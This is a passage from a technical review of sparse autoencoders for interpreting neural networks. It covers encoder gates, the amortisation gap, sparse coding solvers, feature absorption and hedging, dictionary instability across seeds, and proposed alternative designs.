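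The second experiment used five clusters that spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so a k of 8 was enough only for the 6-dimensional cluster. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. BatchTopK can also vary the number of active latents in this way, but the experiment did not test it.

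### SpaDE, a gate based on distance

As an alternative, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, which is a point in the space of activation vectors. The encoder measures the squared distance from the input to every prototype and computes

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

Here λ controls how sharply the code is concentrated on the nearest prototypes. Sparsemax returns the list of non-negative numbers adding up to 1 that is closest to its input. It subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, the code is (0.65, 0.35, 0). If the second squared distance grows to 1.5, the code becomes (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents thus adapts to the input, and a latent can be active in a limited region around its prototype.

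SpaDE reached an F1 score of 1 for both kinds of cluster in the first experiment and adapted to the number of dimensions in the second. On activations from small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, the best SpaDE latents identified parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. On an image model's activations for ten classes of pictures, SpaDE had the best latents for every class, and a few of these identified their class perfectly.

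These results show that the choice of gate can determine which concepts an autoencoder finds. They are weaker evidence that SpaDE suits language models. The experiments used mutually exclusive concepts, such as noun and verb, whereas the superposition hypothesis concerns many features active at once. In the image experiment, the autoencoders had 200 latents for activation vectors of 768 numbers, so they were not overcomplete.

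The values in a SpaDE code add up to 1, so each value measures how close the input is to one prototype compared with the others, rather than how strongly a property is present. Hindupur and colleagues present SpaDE as an example of fitting the gate to the data, not as the best design for every purpose, and warn that it can divide one concept among several overly specialised latents.

### Learning the shape of the gate

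The Rational autoencoder of Yin and colleagues, which has a trainable curve, also produces non-negative codes. Its results suggest which fixed gates could be improved most. The table gives the squared reconstruction error, multiplied by 100, for autoencoders on Pythia-160M. L0 is nearly equal within each row.

| Original gate | Original autoencoder | Further training, frozen curve | Further training, trainable curve |
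|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

When it started from ReLU, the curve developed a smooth jump near zero, close to JumpReLU's built-in shape. This supports the earlier claim that ReLU with an L1 penalty gives latents the wrong values. JumpReLU and TopK had already corrected most of that error, so a better curve improved them only slightly.

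The conversion from TopK also removes the competition between latents. It replaces the selection of the k largest pre-activations with a single threshold, set to the average size of the k-th largest, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs. The reduction in error relative to TopK was larger in less sparse autoencoders, rising from 0.6 per cent at an L0 of about 20 to 13.3 per cent at about 640.

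Besides correcting the values, a trainable curve could in principle be positive only for a middle range of pre-activations, which would let a latent pick out the middle one of three concepts along the same direction. The learned curves that Yin and colleagues describe look like thresholds instead. Since all latents share one curve, a range that suits one latent would also apply to the rest. Yin and colleagues checked that classifiers trained on the codes were as accurate as before, but did not otherwise study whether the new curves make latents easier to interpret.

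## What a one-step encoder cannot recover

Changing the gate, even to a trainable curve, leaves the linear half of the encoder as it was in 2023. Each latent is still computed from a single weighted sum of the activation's entries. A trained encoder applies this same fixed computation to every input instead of searching for the best code for each one. Statisticians call this approach amortised inference, and the resulting loss in code quality is the amortisation gap.

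### A kink in the correct value

The gap already appears in the example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose that latent values cannot be negative and that at most two latents are active at once. The directions divide the plane into three sectors, and any input inside a sector is a combination of the two directions at its edges in exactly one way. Solving for these combinations gives the correct value of latent 1 in the two sectors beside d₁:

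z₁ = x₁ + |x₂|/√3

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the input. In the third sector, opposite d₁, the correct value is 0.

The absolute value puts a kink in this formula along d₁, where latent 1 is active. Starting from a point on d₁, the correct value rises whether x₂ increases or decreases. A ReLU latent can't rise in both directions from a point where it is positive, because ReLU(w·x + b) has the same slope wherever it is positive. For example, the correct value of latent 1 is 1 for both d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₃. The point halfway between these inputs is (1/2, 0), or half of d₁, so the correct value there is 1/2. But any ReLU latent that returns 1 for both inputs also returns 1 halfway between them.

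The encoder can't always turn on the right latents either. Latent 1 should be on in two sectors that together cover 240 degrees, but a ReLU latent turns on only for inputs on one side of a straight line. For the input 3d₁ + d₂, the encoder from the original example computes the pre-activations 2.5, −0.5 and −2. Its code is (2.5, 0, 0) instead of (3, 1, 0), so it misses feature 2. TopK with k = 2 would pick the right pair for any input in this example, because the latent that should be off always has the lowest pre-activation, but the values would still be wrong.

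An encoder with a second layer can compute all three values exactly. Since |x₂| equals ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂), a hidden layer of six ReLU units, two for each latent, is enough.

### The theorem and its scope

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap also occurs beyond this example. Their theorem concerns N features in a space with fewer than N dimensions, where two or more features can be active at once. Even under the conditions in which compressed sensing guarantees that a solver can find the codes, no encoder made of a linear map and a ReLU gives the correct code for every sufficiently sparse input.

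Suppose, for contradiction, that such an encoder existed. When feature 1 is present alone at strength 1, the pre-activation of latent 1 must be 1. Adding feature 2 changes that pre-activation by however much latent 1 responds to feature 2, but the correct value is still 1, so the response must be zero. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so each latent responds only to its own feature. The N latents' responses to the N features then form a diagonal matrix of rank N. But the encoder computes these responses from an activation with fewer than N dimensions, so the matrix's rank must be lower than N.

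Latent 1 would need an encoder direction perpendicular to both d₂ and d₃, but in the plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. The same argument applies to JumpReLU and TopK, because they also pass on the pre-activations of active latents unchanged.

A gate with a different curve would not help either, at least in a related setting. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers features that are either on or off, with random noise in the activation. The ideal encoder would return the probability that a feature is on. If the feature's direction overlaps with another's without being parallel to it, no function of a single weighted sum gives the correct probability for every input.

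O'Neill and colleagues explain that the theorem is consistent with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders can recover sparse codes, because those proofs make weaker claims. The proofs assume that training starts close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and they guarantee recovery only with high probability. The theorem rules out an encoder that is exactly right for all sparse codes, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are on typical inputs.

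*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that a standard autoencoder recovers the optimal codes when the optimal directions are orthogonal, and under some slightly looser conditions if the encoder and decoder weights are separate. The directions in an overcomplete dictionary cannot all be orthogonal, so experiments are needed to measure the gap between the encoder's codes and the optimal ones in practice.

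### Tests with known codes

O'Neill and colleagues built artificial activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. They scored a set of codes by matching each true feature with a latent and averaging the correlations between the paired values, so a perfect set scores 1.

The first experiment trained encoders directly on the correct codes, so the quality of the dictionary did not affect the results. An MLP encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-step encoder. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active at a time, the MLP's advantage was slightly larger.

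In the next test, the encoders had the correct dictionary but had to learn the codes from reconstruction error. The MLP scored nearly 10 per cent higher than the one-step encoder. Inference-time optimisation, which keeps the dictionary fixed and solves for each input's code, scored highest. Here the solver started from the one-step encoder's code and improved it.

The solver helped a lot with the correct dictionary, but it scored about the same as the autoencoder's own encoder when both used the dictionary that the autoencoder had learned. Sparse coding, which learned its own dictionary using codes from a solver, scored more than 10 per cent higher than the other methods.

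These conditions favour sparse coding. The features were independent, exactly 3 were active on every input, and the last test used only 1,024 training inputs. When some features were much more common than others, sparse coding still did best, but by a smaller margin. The tests also compared it only with simple ReLU autoencoders, not with TopK or JumpReLU.

### An MLP encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens. One had a standard encoder, one had an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units, and one used sparse coding with 100 solver steps per batch. GPT-4o wrote a description of each of 500 randomly chosen latents per method, based on the ten tokens that activated the latent most and the output tokens the latent affected most. A second copy of GPT-4o used the description to sort new examples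 into activating and non-activating ones. The F1 score measures how well it sorted them.

| | Standard encoder | MLP encoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average L0 | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | None |
| Median F1 | About 0.6 | 0.83 | About 0.6 |

The L0 for sparse coding leaves out the many latents with values below 0.00001, since the solver never reached exact zeros.

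The MLP encoder reconstructed better with fewer active latents, and its latents were much easier to describe. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a more powerful encoder does not necessarily make latents less interpretable. They could not explain why the MLP did so much better, and they attribute the weaker result for sparse coding to poor tuning. The descriptions came from each latent's strongest activations, so the test provides little evidence about weak activations, where the choice of encoder may matter most.

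### Solving for codes on a trained dictionary

A few months earlier, a Google DeepMind team had used inference-time optimisation to judge dictionaries separately from their encoders. In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024), Lewis Smith describes discarding a trained autoencoder's encoder and computing codes with gradient pursuit, a variant of matching pursuit. After choosing each latent, gradient pursuit adjusts the values of all the chosen latents with one gradient step and sets any negative values to zero.

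On a one-layer language model, the solver achieved significantly higher loss recovered than the original encoders at the same L0. It did very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so it could not make up for bad decoder directions. Part of its advantage may come from the many barely active latents that raise the L0 of standard encoders.

Dictionaries trained with many active latents were better even for very sparse codes. The best one came from an autoencoder with an L0 of 99, and it beat dictionaries from sparser autoencoders even when the solver could use only about 20 latents. Results were similar when the codes came from keeping only the original encoder's largest values. If this holds generally, researchers could train at a high L0 and make the codes sparser afterwards.

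For one latent that Smith examined, the encoder and the solver closely agreed on strong activations, but their values for weak ones were barely correlated. He could not tell whether the weak activations were noise or whether the two methods detected weak features differently. Either way, a small non-zero value in a code depends heavily on the method used to compute it. He saw no obvious difference in interpretability in the few latents he inspected, but did not recommend replacing encoders without a more detailed study.

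A solver also needs far more computation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all the chosen values after every step. For an autoencoder whose latents each connect to only seven dimensions of the activation, about 82 per cent of the latents chosen by the two methods were the same. Refitting the values lowered the relative error by only 0.024 and made the computation 2.6 times slower. For an ordinary dense autoencoder, the solver was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder. That speed may be acceptable for a few thousand tokens, but not for the billions that researchers use in training.

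### Matching pursuit as an encoder

In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues built a less computationally demanding search into the autoencoder. Their design, MP-SAE, uses matching pursuit as the encoder and trains the dictionary through all of the pursuit's steps. Each step subtracts the contribution of the latent it has chosen, so later latents respond only to what the earlier ones left unexplained.

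In the earlier example with the overlapping directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), a tied encoder turned the input 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8) into the code (2.6, 2.2). Matching pursuit also starts by giving latent 1 the value 2.6, but subtracting that latent's contribution leaves (0, 0.8), so latent 2 gets 0.64. The resulting code (2.6, 0.64) is closer to the correct (2, 1), but latent 1 still includes part of the second feature's contribution because matching pursuit never revises a value.

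Encoding in this order suits features that form a hierarchy. If the first step picks a broad category, later steps can pick out the details that distinguish its members. In experiments, MP-SAE recovered hierarchical features that standard autoencoders missed. A companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), reports similar advantages in small experiments on handwritten digits.

MP-SAE assumes that later features add something roughly perpendicular to what earlier ones explain. This assumption may fit poorly where features have no hierarchy, and Costa, Fel and colleagues do not claim that MP-SAE is better for every purpose.

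### When the dictionary is the problem

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad codes come from the encoder or from the dictionary. They built artificial activations from known features and withheld some combinations from training, so that feature 1 appeared with one half of the other features in training and with the other half in testing. They scored the codes by their correlation with the true codes, as O'Neill and colleagues had done.

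As a control, FISTA, the fast solver from classical sparse coding, was given the true dictionary, and it recovered the codes well at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. The paper reports a score of at least 0.95 at every size in its scaling results, but at least 0.83 in its conclusion. Either score shows that the task is solvable with the right dictionary.

When the solver had to use the autoencoder's dictionary instead, scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most autoencoders, close to those of their own encoders. Tuning the solver's sparsity penalty raised scores somewhat, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features, but they remained far below the control. Many of the decoder directions were wrong, and no choice of latent values can correct that.

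Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested sparse coding with a learned dictionary, alternating between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its score rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 inputs. ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs.

Sparse coding lost this advantage as the number of features grew. Its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. With 5,000, its directions were about as far from the true ones as the autoencoders' were. When 10 of those 5,000 features were active, the ReLU autoencoder turned on about 120 latents, only about one of which was correct. Large dictionaries were therefore hard to learn with either method. Real ones often have tens of thousands of latents or more, so sparse coding's success on small problems may not carry over to them.

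The TopK autoencoder with 100 features is an exception, with decoder directions that had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues started sparse coding from this dictionary, the score was already 0.87, and it reached 0.94 within five rounds of updates. The TopK encoder's own codes had scored less than half that in the test with growing training sets. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that once the dictionary is good, the encoder is the weak part, as one would expect from the theorem.

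The encoder can also cause errors in the dictionary, because its outputs are used to train the decoder. Each training step moves a decoder direction in proportion to its latent's value, so wrong values move the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder after training leaves these errors in place. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues, training with an MLP encoder improved the dictionary by about 10 per cent compared with a one-step encoder.

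A larger encoder can fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an autoencoder an extra layer of 256 units and trained it on three features in two dimensions, using only two of the three possible pairs. It recovered the codes for those pairs almost perfectly, but for the third pair it used the latents of the training pairs. A solver with the correct dictionary handles the third pair without difficulty, because it works from the input alone and has not learned which features usually occur together.

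### Results on Gemma

On real activations nobody knows the correct codes, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well classifiers could use the codes each method produced. They computed codes for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 16,384 latents and trained simple classifiers on eight text datasets. Sparse coding averaged 95.79 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.63 for a TopK autoencoder and 95.62 for the raw activations. Sparse coding beat TopK on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six.

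The lead over raw activations is only 0.17 percentage points. The test also used familiar kinds of text, so it doesn't show whether sparse coding works better on new combinations of features. But a solver can run on a dictionary of this size and still produce useful codes.

BeFOND, a method from Vafaii and colleagues, replaces both the encoder and the usual way of training the dictionary. It repeatedly revises its estimates of how likely each latent is to be on, so that a latent which explains part of the activation lowers the estimates for others with overlapping directions. A separate rule speeds up learning for rarely used directions.

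On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND detected concepts with single latents better than the TopK-style and JumpReLU autoencoders it was compared with. With 524,000 latents, it matched the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders on this test after training on about 6 million tokens, while they were trained on 8 billion. It kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the autoencoders mostly levelled off. The improvement on Gemma comes from the whole method, so it doesn't show how much is due to better codes. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative solvers on language models as mixed.

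### Can the model use what a solver finds?

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because a strong solver might find features that the language model itself cannot access. This objection stands even if there is an amortisation gap. Google DeepMind considered the concern important but thought it applied less to inference-time optimisation, because the dictionary still came from an ordinary autoencoder.

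O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to a one-step encoder too strict, because many rounds of attention and MLP computation produce a language model's activations. The example in the plane partly supports them, since two successive ReLU steps can compute the correct values there, and a language model has many layers in which it could do something similar. The MLP encoder's high F1 scores don't show whether the model does this, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use its direction.

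Experiments that change the model's activations are better evidence. Vafaii and colleagues tested whether interventions on latents could change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. BeFOND did this better than all the autoencoders they compared it with, so its latents must have some of the intended effect on the model, even though a solver built them. The test covered only one layer of one model, and it doesn't rule out that some of the other latents represent combinations the model never uses.

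## Whether the decoder directions are the model's own features

No encoder can correct wrong decoder directions, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues found many wrong directions even on artificial data. These errors can arise because the training objectives measure only reconstruction error and the sparsity of the code. In several common situations, a dictionary of wrong directions scores better on these measures than a dictionary of the model's features.

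### Absorption and splitting

Suppose a language model uses the direction (1, 0) for tokens that start with S and the perpendicular direction (0, 1) for the word "snake". The activation vector is then (1, 1) for "snake" and (1, 0) for other S-words. One dictionary contains the model's two directions. Another keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with the sum of the two, scaled to length 1, which is about (0.71, 0.71).

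| | Correct dictionary | Dictionary with the merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| Code for other S-words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "snake" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Active latents on "snake" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty on "snake", with λ = 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every S-word perfectly, but the one with the merged direction uses one fewer active latent on "snake". It therefore has a lower loss under an L1 penalty or a penalty on the number of active latents, and with TopK another latent can be active instead. A one-step encoder can produce these codes. If the letter latent's encoder direction is (1, −1), its value is 1 for other S-words and 0 for "snake".

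Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The latent for words that start with S does not activate on "snake", because the snake latent's decoder direction already includes the direction for the letter.

Absorption gives its full benefit only when one property implies the other, as "snake" implies S. Suppose the second feature occurs without the first in a share q of its appearances. In those cases, the merged direction can reconstruct only half of the squared length of (0, 1), which leaves an error of 0.5. With a penalty of λ per active latent, merging reduces the average penalty by (1 − q)λ and increases the average error by 0.5q. At λ = 0.1, merging lowers the total loss as long as q is below one in six, so a strong tendency to occur together can be enough.

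Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues tested for absorption using the first letters of tokens, because the right answer is always known. They trained linear classifiers to read the first letter from the activations, then looked for tokens where the classifier was right but the letter's latents were off and another latent supplied the letter's direction. In one *Gemma Scope* autoencoder, for example, the latent for S is off on the word "short", which has its own latent. They found the effect across hundreds of autoencoders for language models, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it.

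A researcher who reads only the letter latent's activating examples will not notice the absorption, because every token that activates it starts with S. Its only errors are failures to activate on S words common enough to have their own latents. Absorption also distorts ablation, since subtracting the snake latent's contribution from (1, 1) leaves (0, 0), which removes the first-letter feature along with the snake feature.

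Splitting is a related effect of larger dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in their dictionary of 512 latents and three in their dictionary of 4,096. One of the three was active on digits, another on letters, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The same pressure toward fewer active latents can produce splitting. If mathematical text is always either algebra or geometry, an algebra latent and a geometry latent that each include the general "mathematics" direction can reconstruct it with one latent active at a time instead of two.

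In splitting, every special case of a category has its own latent, and the general latent can disappear. A researcher can still find the whole category, such as all mathematical text, by combining the specialized latents. Absorption is a worse problem for the researcher. It occurs when only some special cases have their own latents, and the general latent remains but doesn't activate on those cases. The general latent then appears to cover the whole category but omits an unknown part of it.

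### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary leaves less room for specialised latents, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Feature Hedging* (2025) that when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, its latents mix correlated features. The reconstruction error causes this mixing, called hedging, so it happens even without pressure for sparsity.

Suppose features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions and strength 1 when present, but only feature 1 has a latent, which is 1 when feature 1 is present and 0 otherwise. Feature 2 is present in half of the inputs that contain feature 1 and in a tenth of the others. To predict feature 2 as well as possible from this latent, the decoder has to output 0.5 along feature 2's direction when the latent is on and 0.1 when it is off. The bias b_dec can supply the 0.1, and the latent adds the other 0.4. The latent's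 best decoder direction before rescaling is therefore (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0).

With that bias, the extra 0.4 lowers the average squared error along feature 2 from 0.41 to 0.25 on inputs that contain feature 1. It also makes the direction wrong on all of those inputs, because feature 2 is either fully present or absent. In general, the unwanted part equals the fraction of inputs with feature 1 that also contain feature 2, minus the fraction of inputs without feature 1 that contain feature 2. It is zero if the features are independent and negative if they tend not to occur together.

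Adding latents reduces hedging, because fewer correlated features are left without a latent of their own, but it increases absorption, because training has more opportunities to fold general features into specific ones. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso think it almost certain that autoencoders for language models meet both conditions for hedging, and they suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons these autoencoders do worse than supervised methods.

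### When L0 is set wrongly

A dictionary with enough latents can still learn mixed directions if too few can be active at once. For example, the model might have two perpendicular features, each with strength 1, and the autoencoder a TopK gate with k = 1. Most inputs contain neither feature, and the rest are divided equally between feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together. The correct dictionary reconstructs the single features perfectly but must drop one when both are present, leaving an error of 1. Its average error over these three kinds of input is 0.33.

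If the merged direction (0.71, 0.71) replaces the direction of feature 2, feature 1 alone and the pair are both reconstructed exactly. Feature 2 alone leaves an error of 0.5, so the average error falls to 0.17. With k = 2, the correct dictionary has no error, while the merged one still has an error on feature 2 alone. The limit on active latents therefore determines which dictionary gives the lower training error.

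In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too high also mixes features, because the autoencoder can then use more latents than there are features present. The pair of directions on either side of the true one, described earlier, is an example.

If so, L0 has a correct value for a given model and dataset, and comparing autoencoders by their tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, as is usual, obscures this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proposed a way to estimate that value from the decoder. Their measure found the correct L0 in toy models, where it was known. In language models, it gave roughly the L0 at which classifiers that use only a few latents worked best, which is encouraging but indirect evidence for the measure.

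By this measure, most commonly used autoencoders have too low an L0. This conflicts with Anthropic's advice, after its June 2024 comparison, to choose a low k because latents that are active very often seemed hard to interpret. Both conclusions can be correct for what was measured, since a latent that merges two correlated features may well be easy to describe.

### Different seeds and different sizes

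The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers check whether separate autoencoders at least agree with one another. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed that sets the initial weights. With about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, two runs shared only about 30 per cent of their latents. Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models and on two datasets. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, even at equal sparsity.

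The other 70 per cent may still be right. If the model has far more features than the dictionary has latents, two runs could each find a different but correct selection. Paulo and Belrose conclude more modestly that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. Agreement between runs would not prove that the directions are the model's own either, because every run minimises the same objective and so may fold S into "snake".

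The results also depend on whether researchers compare directions or codes. Nelson and colleagues cite work in which TopK dictionaries looked stable when judged by the cosine similarity of their directions, but they argue that the codes can still differ. They prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder that reconstructs well has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. The three directions in a plane are a simple example if codes may be negative, since d₁ + d₂ equals −d₃.

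In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these latents had to replace existing ones that behaved similarly. Others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete, and nothing suggests that the larger one was complete.

Leask and colleagues tested whether the latents of a large dictionary were indivisible by training a second sparse autoencoder on the dictionary's decoder directions. Many could be decomposed into interpretable parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

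Absorption would produce this result, because a specific latent that includes the general directions reduces the number of active latents. But the model might also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction is close to those of related properties. The breakdown describes the geometry of the dictionary, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, or looking for basic units with a different method.

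### Trained directions against random ones

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap and colleagues found that the usual summary scores for autoencoders are nearly the same for untrained language models as for trained ones. This weakens interpretable latents as evidence of real features, since an untrained model has not learned any. They suggest two explanations. The text may already consist of many sparse properties, which random weights largely preserve, or the random weights may create superposition of their own. They still think that some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but they object that average scores do not show whether an autoencoder has found any of these.

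*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead used a trained language model and compared fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which parts of the autoencoder stayed at or close to their random starting values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when classifiers used only a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 when researchers used latents to edit what the model represented.

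The interpretability score is less surprising given that training could still adjust the encoder directions and gate when only the decoder was frozen, since what activates a latent depends on these. This explanation does not cover edits, which act through the decoder direction. As Shi and colleagues note in their survey, a high score can therefore come from directions that have barely changed from their initial values. This result is more direct evidence against the benchmarks than against the trained directions, which may still be better in some way that the benchmarks do not measure. But researchers cannot cite such scores as evidence that training has found the model's features.

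### Dictionaries nested inside one another

Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce absorption by changing the training loss. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) order the latents and choose several cut-off points. The latents before each cut-off form one nested dictionary, and the loss sums the reconstruction errors of these dictionaries, each used on its own.

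Suppose the small dictionary in the snake example contains only the letter latent, the full one contains both latents, and each active latent adds a penalty of λ. With the correct directions, the small dictionary reconstructs "snake" as (1, 0), with an error of 1, and the full dictionary has no error, so the total is 1 + 2λ. If the snake latent absorbs the letter, the letter latent is off and the small dictionary returns nothing. Its error is then 2, and the total is 2 + λ. Absorption now gives the higher total whenever λ is below 1.

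Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and on a model trained on simple children's stories. They found less absorption than in ordinary autoencoders, better classification from a few latents, and cleaner removal of a chosen concept, but slightly worse reconstruction. By the standards of earlier comparisons, these autoencoders would have counted as worse, so the result is also an argument against choosing designs by reconstruction alone.

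The small dictionaries introduce an error of their own because they are narrow. If a feature without a latent in the small dictionary occurs more often with a general latent's feature than without it, the small dictionary does best when the general latent includes part of the missing feature's direction. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that nesting reduces absorption but makes this error, called hedging, worse. They proposed weighting the dictionaries differently in the loss so that the two errors partly offset each other. This is a compromise between two kinds of wrong direction, and the best weights presumably depend on how the features are correlated.

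### A design for repeatable results

Nelson and colleagues aim for an autoencoder that is identifiable, meaning that two independent runs, given unlimited data, would produce nearly the same decoder directions and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The definition does not refer to true features, so researchers can test it on any model. Identifiability is also a minimum requirement for recovering the true features, since runs that produce different results cannot all be correct.

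Their design modifies TopK in three ways, each meant to remove what they regard as an obstacle. It uses the AbsTopK gate, so one signed latent can replace two latents with opposite directions. It changes the encoder because a nearly linear encoder cannot, in general, compute the best sparse codes. It also applies a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing, which requires the dictionary to approximately preserve the lengths of sparse codes.

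The original property covers every possible combination of active latents, which is far too many to check, whereas the relaxed version covers only those formed by pooling the active latents of two observed codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that, under the relaxed version, the codes are nearly unique for the data in question. The proof also requires the data to be varied enough that no two latents always occur together.

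Any two latents in use will eventually appear together in such a pool, so the relaxed condition still restricts every pair. In the snake example, this discourages absorption. The letter direction and the merged direction have a dot product of 0.71, so the code (1, −1), whose squared length is 2, produces a vector whose squared length is only about 0.59. The correct directions are perpendicular and preserve lengths exactly. But if the model's own features overlapped, the condition would still push the directions apart, making the dictionary more repeatable but less accurate.

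In the experiments, two versions of the design reconstructed activations better than standard TopK autoencoders and gave more stable results. Some of the reduction in error is expected because the latents are signed, so each can add or subtract a direction. The guarantee holds only for activations like those in the training data, whereas the classical property covers every sufficiently sparse code.

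### What neighbouring inputs share

The objective also treats the codes of different inputs as statistically independent. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, studied autoencoders for vision models, which divide an image into a grid of patches and compute an activation vector for each. The usual loss is the sum of a separate term for each patch, so shuffling the patches leaves it unchanged.

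Patches in real images are not independent, because a single lawn or staircase can cover many of them. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image did. An autoencoder that processes each patch independently can split one lawn among several latents without penalty. If latents A and B reconstruct grass equally well, the sequence A, B, A across three neighbouring patches has the same error and L0 as A, A, A.

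The proposed repair, Spatial-SAE, splits each code into a smooth part that neighbouring patches should share and a local part for edges and small objects. The loss includes the squared differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring codes. With latent values of 1 and equal weights, these differences add up to 4 if three patches in a row activate latents A, B, A, and to 0 if they activate A, A, A.

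On artificial data with known concepts, this recovered the concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. Mencattini and colleagues also tried it on DINOv2 with four gates, and with each one the latents covered whole regions more often and matched labelled concepts better. Reconstruction became worse, mainly for fine spatial detail. They argue that this detail does not contain concepts, though a researcher interested in textures or thin outlines might disagree. *Priors in Time* makes a similar case for language, where the usual loss ignores the order of the tokens.

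### Whether the neurons were the features all along

All these repairs are based on the premise that the model's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The model's neurons can take positive or negative values, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

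His argument begins with older evidence for superposition. A neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers, including Cammarata, thought the model had packed the two together arbitrarily. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He thinks a neuron that seems to have several meanings usually has one that has extended to related cases. For example, one language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

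If he is right, the autoencoder with 2d latents that merely copies the neurons is worth reconsidering. When trained on an MLP block, it has exactly one latent per pole. The objection was that its latents would be polysemantic and too many would be active at once.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), addresses the second point. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is an easy comparison. In a stricter test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token, which undid 73 per cent of the recoverable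 damage from removing the neuron. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

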